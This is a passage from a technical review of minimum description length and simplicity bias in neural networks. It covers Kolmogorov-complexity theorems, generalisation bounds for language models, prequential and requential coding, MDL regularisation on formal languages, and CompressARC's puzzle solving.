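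N ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) grows. A weight of δ or −δ adds 1 to N, larger weights add more and zeros add nothing, so the best network has at most N non-zero weights.

To show that N cannot be much smaller than this, Musat turns the network into a program made up of a fixed-length simulator and a list of the non-zero weights. After he removes neurons that receive no input, the weights fit into tables with at most N rows and N columns. Recording each weight's column takes about log₂ N bits. Recording the weights' values and the number of weights in each row adds only an amount proportional to N. The program is therefore about N log₂ N bits long. It cannot be shorter than K(f), so N must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

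The other half of the proof turns a program of n bits into a network that stores the program in a square table of weights, as a pattern of zeros and δs. The position of each non-zero weight carries information, so a table with about n/(log₂ n)² rows and columns needs only about n/log₂ n non-zero weights to have a different pattern for every n-bit program. A small circuit reads the table, and another part of the network, whose size does not depend on n, runs the program. As n grows, the share of the total taken up by these two parts shrinks towards zero.

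The formula becomes accurate only for extremely long programs. It gives about 50,000 non-zero weights for a program of a million bits, but the table in the proof needs about 376,000. Even for a trillion bits, the table needs about twice as many as the formula gives. For a 300-bit rule, the recipe gives a table with only 25 entries, which cannot store 300 bits. We therefore cannot use the theorem to determine which of two short rules needs smaller weights.

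The theorem also describes only the global optimum, the network with the smallest possible weights, and does not show that gradient descent finds it. The best network under weight decay compresses the data about as well as the best two-part code only if the decay strength matches the logarithm of the total code length, which a user would not know in advance.

The result also does not easily extend from the best network to random ones. Musat considers looped networks of increasing size whose weights are drawn independently. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce output. He leaves open whether random networks in the first case could still favour short programs.

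In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) proves a looser result for residual networks without loops. He measures a function's complexity by the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that approximates it to within an error ε. He measures a network's complexity by R, the sum of the sizes of its weights, each scaled by its influence on the output. One can remove all but about R²/ε² of the connections without changing the output by more than ε, so a small circuit can approximate a network with a small R. He can also turn a small circuit into a network with a small R if the function is smooth enough.

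Converting a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates in the worst case. Minimising R might therefore produce a circuit with a million gates where 1,000 would do, ignoring constants. The result applies to functions for which halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. In this case, the functions that small circuits can approximate form a nearly convex set, so averaging several of them does not require a disproportionately large circuit. Jacot hopes to use this to prove that gradient descent finds small circuits, but has not yet done so.

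The two theorems also use different measures of simplicity. Musat's networks can repeat a step a billion times without extra weights, whereas a circuit needs new gates for each repetition, so circuit size depends on the amount of computation as well as on description length.

### When "simple" does not mean "short"

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, defines simplicity by how the loss behaves around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Apart from logarithmic factors,

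V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

for small ε, where c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that more of the surrounding settings work almost as well.

If the loss is w² for a single weight w, it stays below ε for all w between −√ε and √ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, then λ = 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the acceptable range is 0.02 wide in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. When the loss is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss, but in neural networks the weights interact, so this count no longer gives λ.

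A Bayesian learner's preference among solutions depends on their loss and their learning coefficient, λ. After n examples, the probability of a region of weights with average loss L is roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). If two regions have equal loss, then after 10,000 examples the one whose λ is lower by 1 is about 10,000 times as probable.

A program that tolerates errors can have a smaller λ than a shorter but more fragile one. Suppose that a machine reads each bit of a program several times as it runs, with a small chance of misreading it each time. If these error chances are the parameters, each bit adds at most 1/2 to λ. If the program still gives the right answer after s misreadings of a bit, perhaps because it repeats the calculation and takes a majority vote, that bit adds at most 1/(s + 2). Suppose also that these contributions add up. A program of 100 fragile bits that each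 add the full 1/2 then has λ = 50. A program of 150 bits that each tolerate two misreadings has λ of at most 37.5, so the Bayesian learner prefers the longer program.

The learning coefficient also depends on the data, since a weight that doesn't affect the network's output on inputs that occur adds nothing to it. It is still unclear how far Bayesian preferences of this kind carry over to networks trained by gradient descent.

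### Tasks where the usual bias hurts

ReLU networks favour functions whose output changes gradually with the input. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this preference is harmful. They replaced ReLU with an adjustable curve made of straight segments between about 50 points. An inner loop trained a network with the curve held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to reduce the loss on held-out examples. To measure a network's complexity, they added up the rises and falls in its output along straight lines between training examples.

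For image classification, learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLU. One that started as ReLU became close to GeLU, a smoothed version already in wide use. When the networks had to predict the class number as a quantity from the same images, learned activation functions clearly raised accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

The bias also hurt performance on many of 16 real-world tabular datasets, where a small change in one entry, such as from one day of the week to the next, can change the answer abruptly. Ordinary ReLU networks often did worse than decision trees, which make sharp yes-or-no splits, but networks with learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU networks already did quite well on some.

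The learned curves also made a large difference in arithmetic. On addition modulo 27, networks that used them generalised about ten times as fast as ReLU networks, and the delay seen in grokking essentially disappeared. A single curve learned from 22 arithmetic tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9 to 61.5 per cent. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the learned curves, because the outer loop had chosen them using the same tasks. Some of these networks also lost accuracy with prolonged training, whereas ReLU networks that had grokked kept theirs.

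For modular addition, the learned curves resembled sine waves, which suit the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found. Addition modulo 97 has a short description, but it is not the kind of simple function that ReLU networks favour, because the answer falls from 96 to 0 when the sum reaches 97.

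## How can the description length of a trained network be measured?

The size of a trained network's file can greatly overstate how much the network has learned. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits. With that figure as the description length, the Occam bound gives no guarantee for fewer than about 11 billion training examples. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, point out that a network with billions of weights must have a short description if it has trained on only a few examples. Anyone could rebuild it from the random seed for its starting weights, the training program and those examples, even if its final weights look like billions of unrelated numbers.

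No method is sure to find the shortest description of a trained network, but any code that reproduces the network gives an upper limit on that description's length, and an upper limit is enough to apply the Occam bound.

### Compressing the weights

The most direct approach is to shrink the file that stores the network's weights. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, for example with 4 bits instead of 16. Pruning sets the weights that matter least to zero, so the description only has to record the remaining weights and their positions.

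Low-dimensional training makes a network compressible from the start by restricting how its weights can change:

θ = θ₀ + Pw

Here θ₀ is the random starting weights, w is a short list of adjustable numbers, and P is a fixed random table that spreads those numbers over all the weights. A receiver can generate θ₀ and P from a seed agreed in advance, so the description needs little more than w. If w has 10,000 numbers of 4 bits each, it takes 40,000 bits, whether the network has a million weights or a billion.

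*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces the use of such codes in generalisation bounds to work by Zhou and colleagues and by Arora and colleagues in the late 2010s. The first useful guarantees of this kind were for image classifiers.

### Guarantees for language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first useful guarantees for language models. Because the tokens in a document depend on one another, they counted each document as a single example. They also had to cap the loss, which otherwise has no upper limit because the model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero. To do this, they mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing, which limits the loss to log₂(V/α) bits for a vocabulary of V tokens. With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the cap is about 19 bits.

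They trained a network of 124 million weights with the same design as GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. To compress it, they combined low-dimensional training with LoRA, which represents the change to each table of weights as the product of two much thinner tables. The bound guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token on new documents, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The measured loss was 10.53.

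The guarantee applied to a poor model that often wrote ungrammatical text. A model of the same design, trained in the ordinary way, reached a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits, far worse than guessing.

A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, derived a bound that counts every token as a data point. Their larger dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, enough to give guarantees for much longer descriptions, so they could use published models that write good text and compress them by quantisation alone. The table shows their results at 2 bits per weight for LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta.

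| Model | Guaranteed loss, bits per token | Guaranteed error on the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The guarantee gets worse as models grow, because the description length is proportional to the number of weights. At exactly 2 bits per weight, 70 billion weights add about 20 percentage points to the bound on the error, and 7 billion add about 6.

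The guarantee is also narrower than the earlier one, because it covers freshly drawn next tokens only for contexts that occur in the dataset. Lotfi and colleagues argue that predicting these tokens still requires generalisation, since many different tokens can plausibly follow the same context.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) increased the training data in proportion to the number of weights. Larger models lost less accuracy when quantised, and their loss varied less from token to token, so the generalisation guarantees improved with size.

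Compressing a network further does not always tighten the guarantee. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies the method to models fine-tuned to grade text. On its larger benchmarks, quantising to 2 bits loosened the guarantee, because the extra errors outweighed the bits saved.

Compression also affects rules and stored facts differently. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions, and other models on random sequences of the same numbers. As they quantised the models more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences far sooner than the generated ones. A rule therefore seems to need less precision in a network's weights than a list of arbitrary facts does.

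### The prequential code

The prequential code describes a network through its training instead of its weights. Alice has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and Bob has only the inputs. They start with identical copies of an untrained network and agree on every detail of training, including the random seed.

Alice sends the first 250 labels at 1 bit each, since neither copy has learned anything yet. Both then train on those labels and end up with the same network. She encodes the next 250 labels using that network's predictions, which Bob can calculate too, and they continue in this way:

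| Labels sent | Labels already used for training | Bits per label | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | 0 | 1.0 | 250 |
| 251–500 | 250 | 0.6 | 150 |
| 501–750 | 500 | 0.3 | 75 |
| 751–1,000 | 750 | 0.1 | 25 |

The message takes 500 bits. Bob then trains on all 1,000 labels and obtains the final network, although Alice never sent him a weight.

Suppose that the final network could encode the same labels in 20 bits. The difference is called the regret:

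regret = prequential code length − code length under the final network = 500 − 20 = 480 bits

This is how much more Alice had to send because Bob did not start with the trained network, so it is an estimate of the network's description length.

The statistician Philip Dawid developed prequential coding in the 1980s. Yang and colleagues credit Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier (2018) with showing that it effectively compresses a dataset and a deep network together. Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the total code length must include the network's description length, because the receiver ends up with both the labels and the network.

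However, the regret is not the length of an actual message. Every bit Alice sends encodes a label, and no 480-bit part of the message would give Bob the network on its own. Qiu and colleagues therefore call such estimates non-rigorous.

The regret also depends on how Alice divides the data. If she uses two blocks of 500, the first takes 500 bits and the second about 150, at 0.3 bits per label. The regret rises to 630 bits, even if the final network is the same.

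### What Yang and colleagues prove

Yang and colleagues try to make Blier and Ollivier's argument rigorous. They prove that the regret, averaged over training sets, is at least the description length of the trained weights in a particular code. If training is deterministic, that length is −log₂ T, where T is the probability that training would produce the same weights if the inputs stayed the same and the labels were redrawn from their true source.

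This length can differ greatly from the size of a compressed file. For example, if each photograph had only one possible label, the photographs would determine the weights, so T would be 1 and the length would be zero. Nobody can write out the code, because it depends on the true source of the labels.

The proof assumes that the final network gives its training labels at least as high a probability as an observer could infer from the weights, knowing the inputs, the training procedure and the source of the labels. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when the network fits its data almost perfectly and many sets of labels lead to the same weights. The assumption fails when the network underfits, or when it memorises so strongly that the labels can be inferred from its weights. They cannot check the assumption directly, and it may fail quite often, since changing one label probably changes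 high-precision weights at least slightly.

They also derive a bound on test error from the regret, but for deterministic training the bound never rules out any error rate. The description of the training has to state which examples were used for training and which for testing. Suppose there are N possible ways to split them, and a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong. A random split would put all the right answers in the training set and all the wrong ones in the test set with probability 1/N. The formula rules out only outcomes less likely than 1/N, so it allows an error of 100 per cent however small the regret is.

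### Does the regret track generalisation?

The experimental results are more informative than the bound. On CIFAR10, Yang and colleagues trained 540 image networks that differed in depth, weight decay, batch size, random seed and the sample of 15,000 training images. They divided each sample into up to 40 blocks of increasing size. Among networks with training accuracy above 85 per cent, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with both the gap between training and test error and the gap in loss. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

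Correlations were again 0.9 or higher across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Three networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on any description length. All three had training accuracy below 25 per cent, so the theorem did not apply to them.

The correlations partly follow from how the regret is calculated. In the example with 1,000 labels, encoding a label takes an average of 0.5 bits before the network has trained on it and 0.02 bits afterwards, so the regret is 0.48 bits per label. The regret per label is therefore an average gap between performance on unseen examples and on training examples. We should expect it to be large for networks whose final gap is large, whether or not description length explains generalisation.

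The correlations also don't show that reducing the regret would improve a network. Weight decay, for example, could change both the regret and the gap without one causing the other. Nor does a small gap guarantee a low test error, since a network that does equally badly on training and test examples has no gap. The regret is useful in practice because it can be measured from the training data alone.

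### Compressing signals instead of weights

The information bottleneck method measures compression in the outputs of a network's layers instead of in its weights. It uses the mutual information between an input X and a layer's output Z, which is the number of bits of information that Z provides about X. On this view, a network generalises well if its layers discard details of the input that do not help to predict the label.

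Measuring how much a layer's output reveals about the input can miss memorisation. A network that has memorised random labels, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did, could have a layer that outputs only the stored label. With ten classes, that output reveals at most 3.3 bits about any image, so it looks highly compressed even though the weights store every label. Kawaguchi and colleagues corrected the theory in 2023 by adding a term for how much the trained layers depend on the training set. Yang and colleagues show that the description length of the weights is an upper limit on this term, which connects compression of the weights with compression of the layer's output.

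Yang and colleagues also compared the regret with several measures from Kawaguchi and colleagues' study of CIFAR10, which had used the same grid of settings. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with both the gap in loss and the gap in error, while the measure that included the extra term had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72. The regret's advantage was smaller when they compared only how the measures ranked the networks. For the gap in loss, the regret then reached 0.88 and the best bottleneck measure 0.85.

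### Excess description length

The regret counts everything a network learns, including memorised noise. If the 1,000 labels were set by coin tosses, sending them would take about 1,000 bits. A network that then memorised them perfectly would have a regret of about 1,000 bits, although it had learned nothing useful for new cases.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid this by comparing the prequential code with the final network's loss on new examples:

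excess description length = prequential code length − n × test loss

where n is the number of training examples. If the final network in the original example needs 0.09 bits per new label, its excess description length is 500 − 90 = 410 bits. For the coin tosses, it is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0, provided that the network still gives even odds on new cases. A network that became confident through memorising would have a test loss above 1 bit, and the result would be negative.

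Donoway and colleagues designed the measure for fine-tuning, in which a trained language model receives further training on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning can elicit a capability the model already has or teach it a new one, and in either case the model may fail a test beforehand and pass it afterwards. The difference matters for safety because even someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with very little data.

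Eliciting a capability should require few bits relative to the improvement. The excess description length per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows, because the first examples show the model which of its existing abilities to use. Teaching a new capability should require many more bits, and the excess per example may rise before it falls. Suppose a task depends on 100 separate facts, and each example shows one of them at random. It takes about 519 examples on average to see them all. If the model can handle new cases only once it has learned most of the facts, each example contributes more to generalisation as the model gets closer to learning them all.

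Donoway and colleagues report that a companion study found both patterns in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. First teaching a model multiplication in a different notation turned a teaching task into an eliciting one and reduced the information the model needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Randomly shuffling the labels reduced the excess description length to nearly zero.

The measure depends on the training procedure, so a different learning rate can change it even if the final model performs equally well. Learning the required answer format can also produce a burst of early progress that looks like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. A high value shows that the model predicts new cases better, but not whether it has learned a general procedure or a statistical regularity that happens to work.

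### A shorter code for language models

Prequential codes are too long to give useful guarantees for language models. Because text is partly unpredictable, even a perfect model would need some bits for every token, so the code keeps growing after the model has stopped learning. Qiu and colleagues found that, for models with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, the prequential code was longer than the uncompressed 32-bit weights.

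An alternative, requential coding, avoids encoding the exact text. A teacher model trains on real text, while a student model trains on text that it generates itself. At each step, Alice and Bob use a shared random seed to generate the same list of candidate batches from the student. Alice chooses one by a rule that makes her choices follow the teacher's probabilities, and she sends Bob only its position in the list. He can then train his copy of the student on the same batch without having the teacher.

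Apart from a small overhead, the number of bits needed to encode each choice equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. Suppose the student assigns two words equal probability and the teacher assigns them 75 and 25 per cent. Sending a particular word using the student's probabilities takes 1 bit, but the divergence is 0.19 bits. If the two models assign the same probabilities, encoding a choice takes close to zero bits, however unpredictable the text is.

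In the experiments, the cost per token was one to two orders of magnitude below that of the prequential code. Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. When Qiu and colleagues trained models on 20 tokens per weight, they needed about 1 bit per weight, and the guarantees improved with model size. These guarantees were better than those from an imaginary 4-bit quantisation that lost no accuracy. (The same code provides an estimate of epiplexity, the structure in a dataset that a learner with limited computation can extract.)

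The code describes the student exactly, so the guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher. Calculating the code's length takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training, but using the code to send a model would usually be impractical, because the number of candidates Alice must examine grows exponentially with the divergence.

When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its description length rose so quickly that the guarantee was best after about one pass. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the code includes every bit the student ever received, even information it has since forgotten.

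## What happens when a network is trained to have a short description?

Researchers can include a network's description length in its loss, so that training shortens the description while fitting the data. This can favour exact rules over approximations. However, such a loss is often easier to define than to minimise.

### Paying for precision

Some of a network's weights can change a great deal with little effect on its predictions, so recording them to many decimal places wastes bits. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, therefore gave each weight a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) instead of a single value. Training adjusts the mean and the spread of every curve to minimise

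total bits = Σ KL(Qᵢ‖P) + average of −log₂ p(labels | inputs, weights)

Here Qᵢ is the curve for weight i, and P is a curve the sender and receiver have agreed on. The average is over weights drawn at random from the curves Qᵢ.

Suppose P has mean 0 and spread 1. A weight with mean 0.5 and spread 0.01 takes 6.1 bits to describe, but with a spread of 0.5 it takes only 0.64 bits. A weight whose curve is identical to P takes no bits. But random variation in the weights makes the predictions less reliable, which raises the second term. Training therefore makes a weight precise only if the precision saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the weight's description.

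Alice can send a weight using a net 0.64 bits. She uses a string of random bits to pick an exact value from the weight's curve, then sends that value to a precision of about one part in a million, which takes about 21.69 bits on average. Once Bob has all the labels, he can repeat Alice's training and recover the curve. From the curve and the value, he can work out the random bits she used, about 21.05 of them. These bits could have carried another message, so only the difference counts towards the weight's description length. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit the statistician Chris Wallace with introducing this "bits-back" argument in 1990.

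Hinton and van Camp tested the method by training a network with 521 weights on 105 molecules, each described by 128 numbers, to predict how effective each molecule was. They measured error on 420 other molecules as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average. Without any penalty, the network had an error of 0.967, hardly better than guessing the average. Ordinary weight decay reduced this to 0.317 at best, and the new method reduced it to 0.286.

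To get this result, Hinton and van Camp had to phase in the penalty on the weights' description length, starting at a twentieth of its full value. When they applied the full penalty from the start, training quickly made all the weights equal, and the network predicted the average for every molecule. This useless network had the lowest total description length of any solution they found, which they called a serious embarrassment for MDL or for their way of describing the weights.

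Their exact calculation worked only for networks with one hidden layer and a simple output. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) later introduced an approximate version for most kinds of network.

### Exact rules for small languages

Formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by precise rules, are a good test of whether a short description leads to an exact rule. One such language, aⁿbⁿ, contains every string of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network that predicts the next symbol has to count the a's to know when the string will end, but a rough count is enough for most short strings.

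Lan, Chemla and Katzir studied this language in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), using LSTMs, networks that read a string one symbol at a time and keep a memory of it. They compared a network that counts perfectly with the best one they had trained. The ordinary prediction loss was 0.358 around both, although the best accuracy on test strings was 100 per cent around the perfect network and 77 per cent around the trained one. Adding a weak penalty on squared weights raised the loss to about 37,000 around the perfect network and 42 around the trained one. The total description length was 3,920 around the perfect network and 5,880 around the trained one, so MDL was the only objective that favoured perfect counting.

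In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six languages. Besides aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, they used correctly matched brackets of one or two kinds, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language they had a small recurrent network that gave every possible next symbol its true probability. They built the networks for the sums and the English fragment by hand, and took the others from earlier work or a previous search.

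The minimum description length (MDL) code records a network's units and connections, and writes each weight as a fraction. The weight 1/10 has a short code, but 0.02234 has a long one because it is 1,117/50,000. The experiments compared MDL with L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights, and L2, which penalises their squares, as weight decay does. A fourth condition had no penalty but limited a network's description to three times the length of the perfect network's.

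The length of a weight written as a fraction jumps as the weight changes, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. They started with populations of random networks plus one copy of the perfect network. The algorithm repeatedly picked two networks and replaced the lower-scoring one with a randomly altered copy of the other. The alterations could change weights or add or remove units and connections.

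The table shows how many more bits the final networks needed for test strings than the theoretical minimum, in per cent:

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| English fragment | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

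The slightly negative figure is possible because the test set is finite. Many of the large gaps come from networks that assigned zero probability to a correct symbol, which would make the score infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced these zeros with 10⁻¹⁰, so the exact sizes of those gaps are somewhat arbitrary.

On aⁿbⁿ, the network selected with L2 had smaller weights than the perfect network (a sum of squares of 2.9 instead of 15), but a longer description (600 bits instead of 139). A small weight can store a lot of information in its later digits, and L2 does not penalise this. Musat's theorem linking small weights to short programs avoids the problem by requiring every weight to be a multiple of a fixed step.

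MDL shortened the two hand-built networks by more than half, from 967 to 431 bits for the sums and from 870 to 414 for the English fragment. But for two kinds of bracket, it replaced the perfect network with one that was only approximately correct. The new network was 252 bits shorter and needed about 9 more bits to encode the training strings, so its total was lower, which is what MDL selects for. If those extra bits grew in proportion to the data, the perfect network would have the lower total with nearly 30 times as many training strings. The shortened network for the English fragment also gave at least one correct symbol a probability of zero.

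When the genetic algorithm could change only the weights, MDL stayed within 0.8 per cent of the minimum on all six languages. L1 and L2 also did well on the first two languages, but L2 was 39 per cent above the minimum on the English fragment.

Abudy and colleagues also took networks that were perfect for three languages and trained them further by gradient descent, without MDL. The networks moved away from the perfect solution with an L1 or L2 penalty, and slightly with no penalty. With L1 and L2, most networks' fit to the training strings also got worse, so overfitting cannot explain why they moved. These runs used only one penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might have done less harm.

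### Do these results carry over to larger networks?

These experiments mainly test whether MDL keeps an exact rule that the search already has. At least three of the perfect networks came from earlier searches for short descriptions, so MDL had an advantage on those languages. The networks were also tiny. Each perfect one could be described in fewer than 1,000 bits, yet a single run of the genetic algorithm used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours. Abudy and colleagues suggest that MDL could help transformers too, but they did not test this.

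Shaw and colleagues worked on transformers directly. They wanted a description-length objective that could make use of any computable pattern in the data, since a code designed for one kind of pattern may give another an unnecessarily long description. Their standard of comparison is the best total that any computable function f can achieve:

C = min over f of [K(f) − log₂ p(labels | inputs, f)]

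A transformer of a given size can run only programs that need limited time and memory. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of codes, one for each pair of time and memory limits. The family is asymptotically optimal if the shortest total under each code is at most a constant above the best total for programs that stay within its limits. The constant must not depend on the data or the limits. For such a family, the shortest total comes within a constant of C as the limits grow.

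The proof that such a family exists relies on building a transformer that simulates a general-purpose computer. Extra symbols in front of the input hold the program, and adding layers lets the program run for longer. The simulator's description has a fixed length, so a 300-bit program takes 300 bits plus that fixed amount to describe, however large the transformer is.

This first code allows only weights that come from translating a program, so gradient descent cannot use it. Shaw and colleagues then proved that a version of Hinton and van Camp's objective is also asymptotically optimal. In this version, P is a mixture of several Gaussians that training can move, so weights that cluster around a few values take fewer bits to describe. All the layers share the same weights, so adding layers does not lengthen the description. The unused part of the program store adds nothing to the description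 length because its weights can keep the same distribution as P.

Shaw and colleagues tested the objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. A transformer can fit short training strings without learning a procedure that works for longer ones. The researchers trained some transformers from random weights and others from weights compiled from a short program for parity.

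| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction loss only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Constructed | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so neither network that started from random weights had learned a general procedure. With the same objective, gradient descent found a network whose description was more than 3,000 times as long as the constructed network's.

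### The objective and the search

An objective ranks networks, but the search determines which ones training reaches. For parity, the failure came from the search, because the objective ranked the general solution far above the one that training found. For Hinton and van Camp's molecule data, the problem was the objective, which gave the best score to a useless network. Hinton and van Camp obtained a useful network only by changing the course of training so that it did not reach the objective's minimum.

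If researchers know a good solution, they can compare its loss with that of the trained network to tell whether the search or the objective is at fault. If the good solution has a lower loss, this suggests that the search failed to find it. A higher loss suggests that the objective favours a worse network. This test is hard to apply to photographs or ordinary text, because nobody can write down the ideal network.

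To find out why the search failed, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to copy its input. The Gaussians in P merged into one broad cluster, whereas the constructed solution used several narrow ones. Once the clusters merge, weights close to a few exact values no longer get a short code. The researchers suggest looking for training methods that prevent this, or for other objectives with the same guarantee.

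One alternative may be to search for a prompt instead of changing all the weights. Shaw and colleagues calculate that a code with coarsely rounded weights, shared layers and a program store of adjustable length comes close to the ideal, adding only the logarithm of the memory limit, or about 20 bits for a limit of a million symbols. They see this as fairly encouraging for methods that search over prompt text, but the result again describes the shortest description, not how to find it.

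### Solving puzzles by compressing them

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) made the search easier by designing a network for one kind of problem, the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as shifting every object one pixel to the right, and the solver must produce the missing output of a final pair. Their system, CompressARC, starts with random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle.

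The network turns a block of random numbers into a full set of grids, including the missing one. Training minimises

KL(distribution of the random numbers‖standard Gaussian) + bits needed to correct the known grids

The missing grid does not appear in this loss. If the network finds a compact way to produce the known grids, it will probably fill in the missing one by the same rule.

In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to their position, for example red at the top and blue at the bottom. After training, only 4 of the 18 parts of the random input still carried information. These included the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table matching colours to directions. In some repeats, training removed the information from one of the four parts the network needed, and the network usually failed to recover the right answer. The molecule network had a similar problem,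 because discarding information reduces the loss before the network has learned to use that information.

CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75 per cent of the training puzzles, with two guesses per puzzle. It trained for 2,000 steps on each puzzle, which took about 20 minutes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it ran on a single consumer graphics card. A standard image network, trained only on each puzzle's example pairs, solved 0.75 per cent.

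That comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from compression, because the two systems also had different designs. Liao and Gu built CompressARC so that swapping colours, or rotating or reflecting the grids, changes its output in the same way. They also gave it operations such as shifting by one pixel, and used the training puzzles to guide the design. These choices make many puzzle rules short to describe, much as Python's remainder operator makes addition modulo 97 short to write.

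The loss also leaves out the network's 76,000 weights, although a program that prints the puzzle would have to contain them. Liao and Gu assume that the random numbers and corrections account for most of the program's length. But even at one bit each, the weights would take 76,000 bits, while ten uncompressed 15-by-15 grids take only about 7,500. The loss is therefore a useful approximation to MDL, but it doesn't measure the length of a complete description.

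CompressARC is interesting because it learned from so little data, not because of its score. Other systems now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the language model of that name scored 97.5 per cent. A brute-force search over possible rules, with no neural network, had already reached 40 per cent on a private set of puzzles.

### Genomes and decision rules

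The human genome strictly limits the description length of the brain. It holds about 10⁹ bits, but listing the connections in the human cortex one by one would take at least 10¹⁵, so the genome must encode rules for wiring the brain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a limit could also help artificial networks generalise.

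Shuvaev and colleagues used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, and the genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights, and then used its output as the large network's new starting weights. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times for handwritten digits. They fixed the size of the genomic network in advance, so they did not have to balance accuracy against description length during training.

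The large network for digits had 636,010 parameters and reached about 98 per cent accuracy with ordinary training. Genomic networks with 1,973 parameters in total generated weights for it that gave 94 per cent accuracy without further training, and 613 parameters still gave 79 per cent. On CIFAR10 photographs, a 92-fold reduction in parameters gave 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the fully trained network. Compression did not improve accuracy on new images of the same kind, and its size was measured in parameters, not bits.

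The compressed weights sometimes helped with a different task. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred weights from a task with photographs to one with images of house numbers, starting with all the compressed layers worked as well as starting with the original weights. When they transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes over the data, compared with 4.8 for the original. But transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, and compressed weights from the digit task did not help with pictures of clothing. The bottleneck seems to preserve general features in the early layers, but it does not remove everything specific to the original task.

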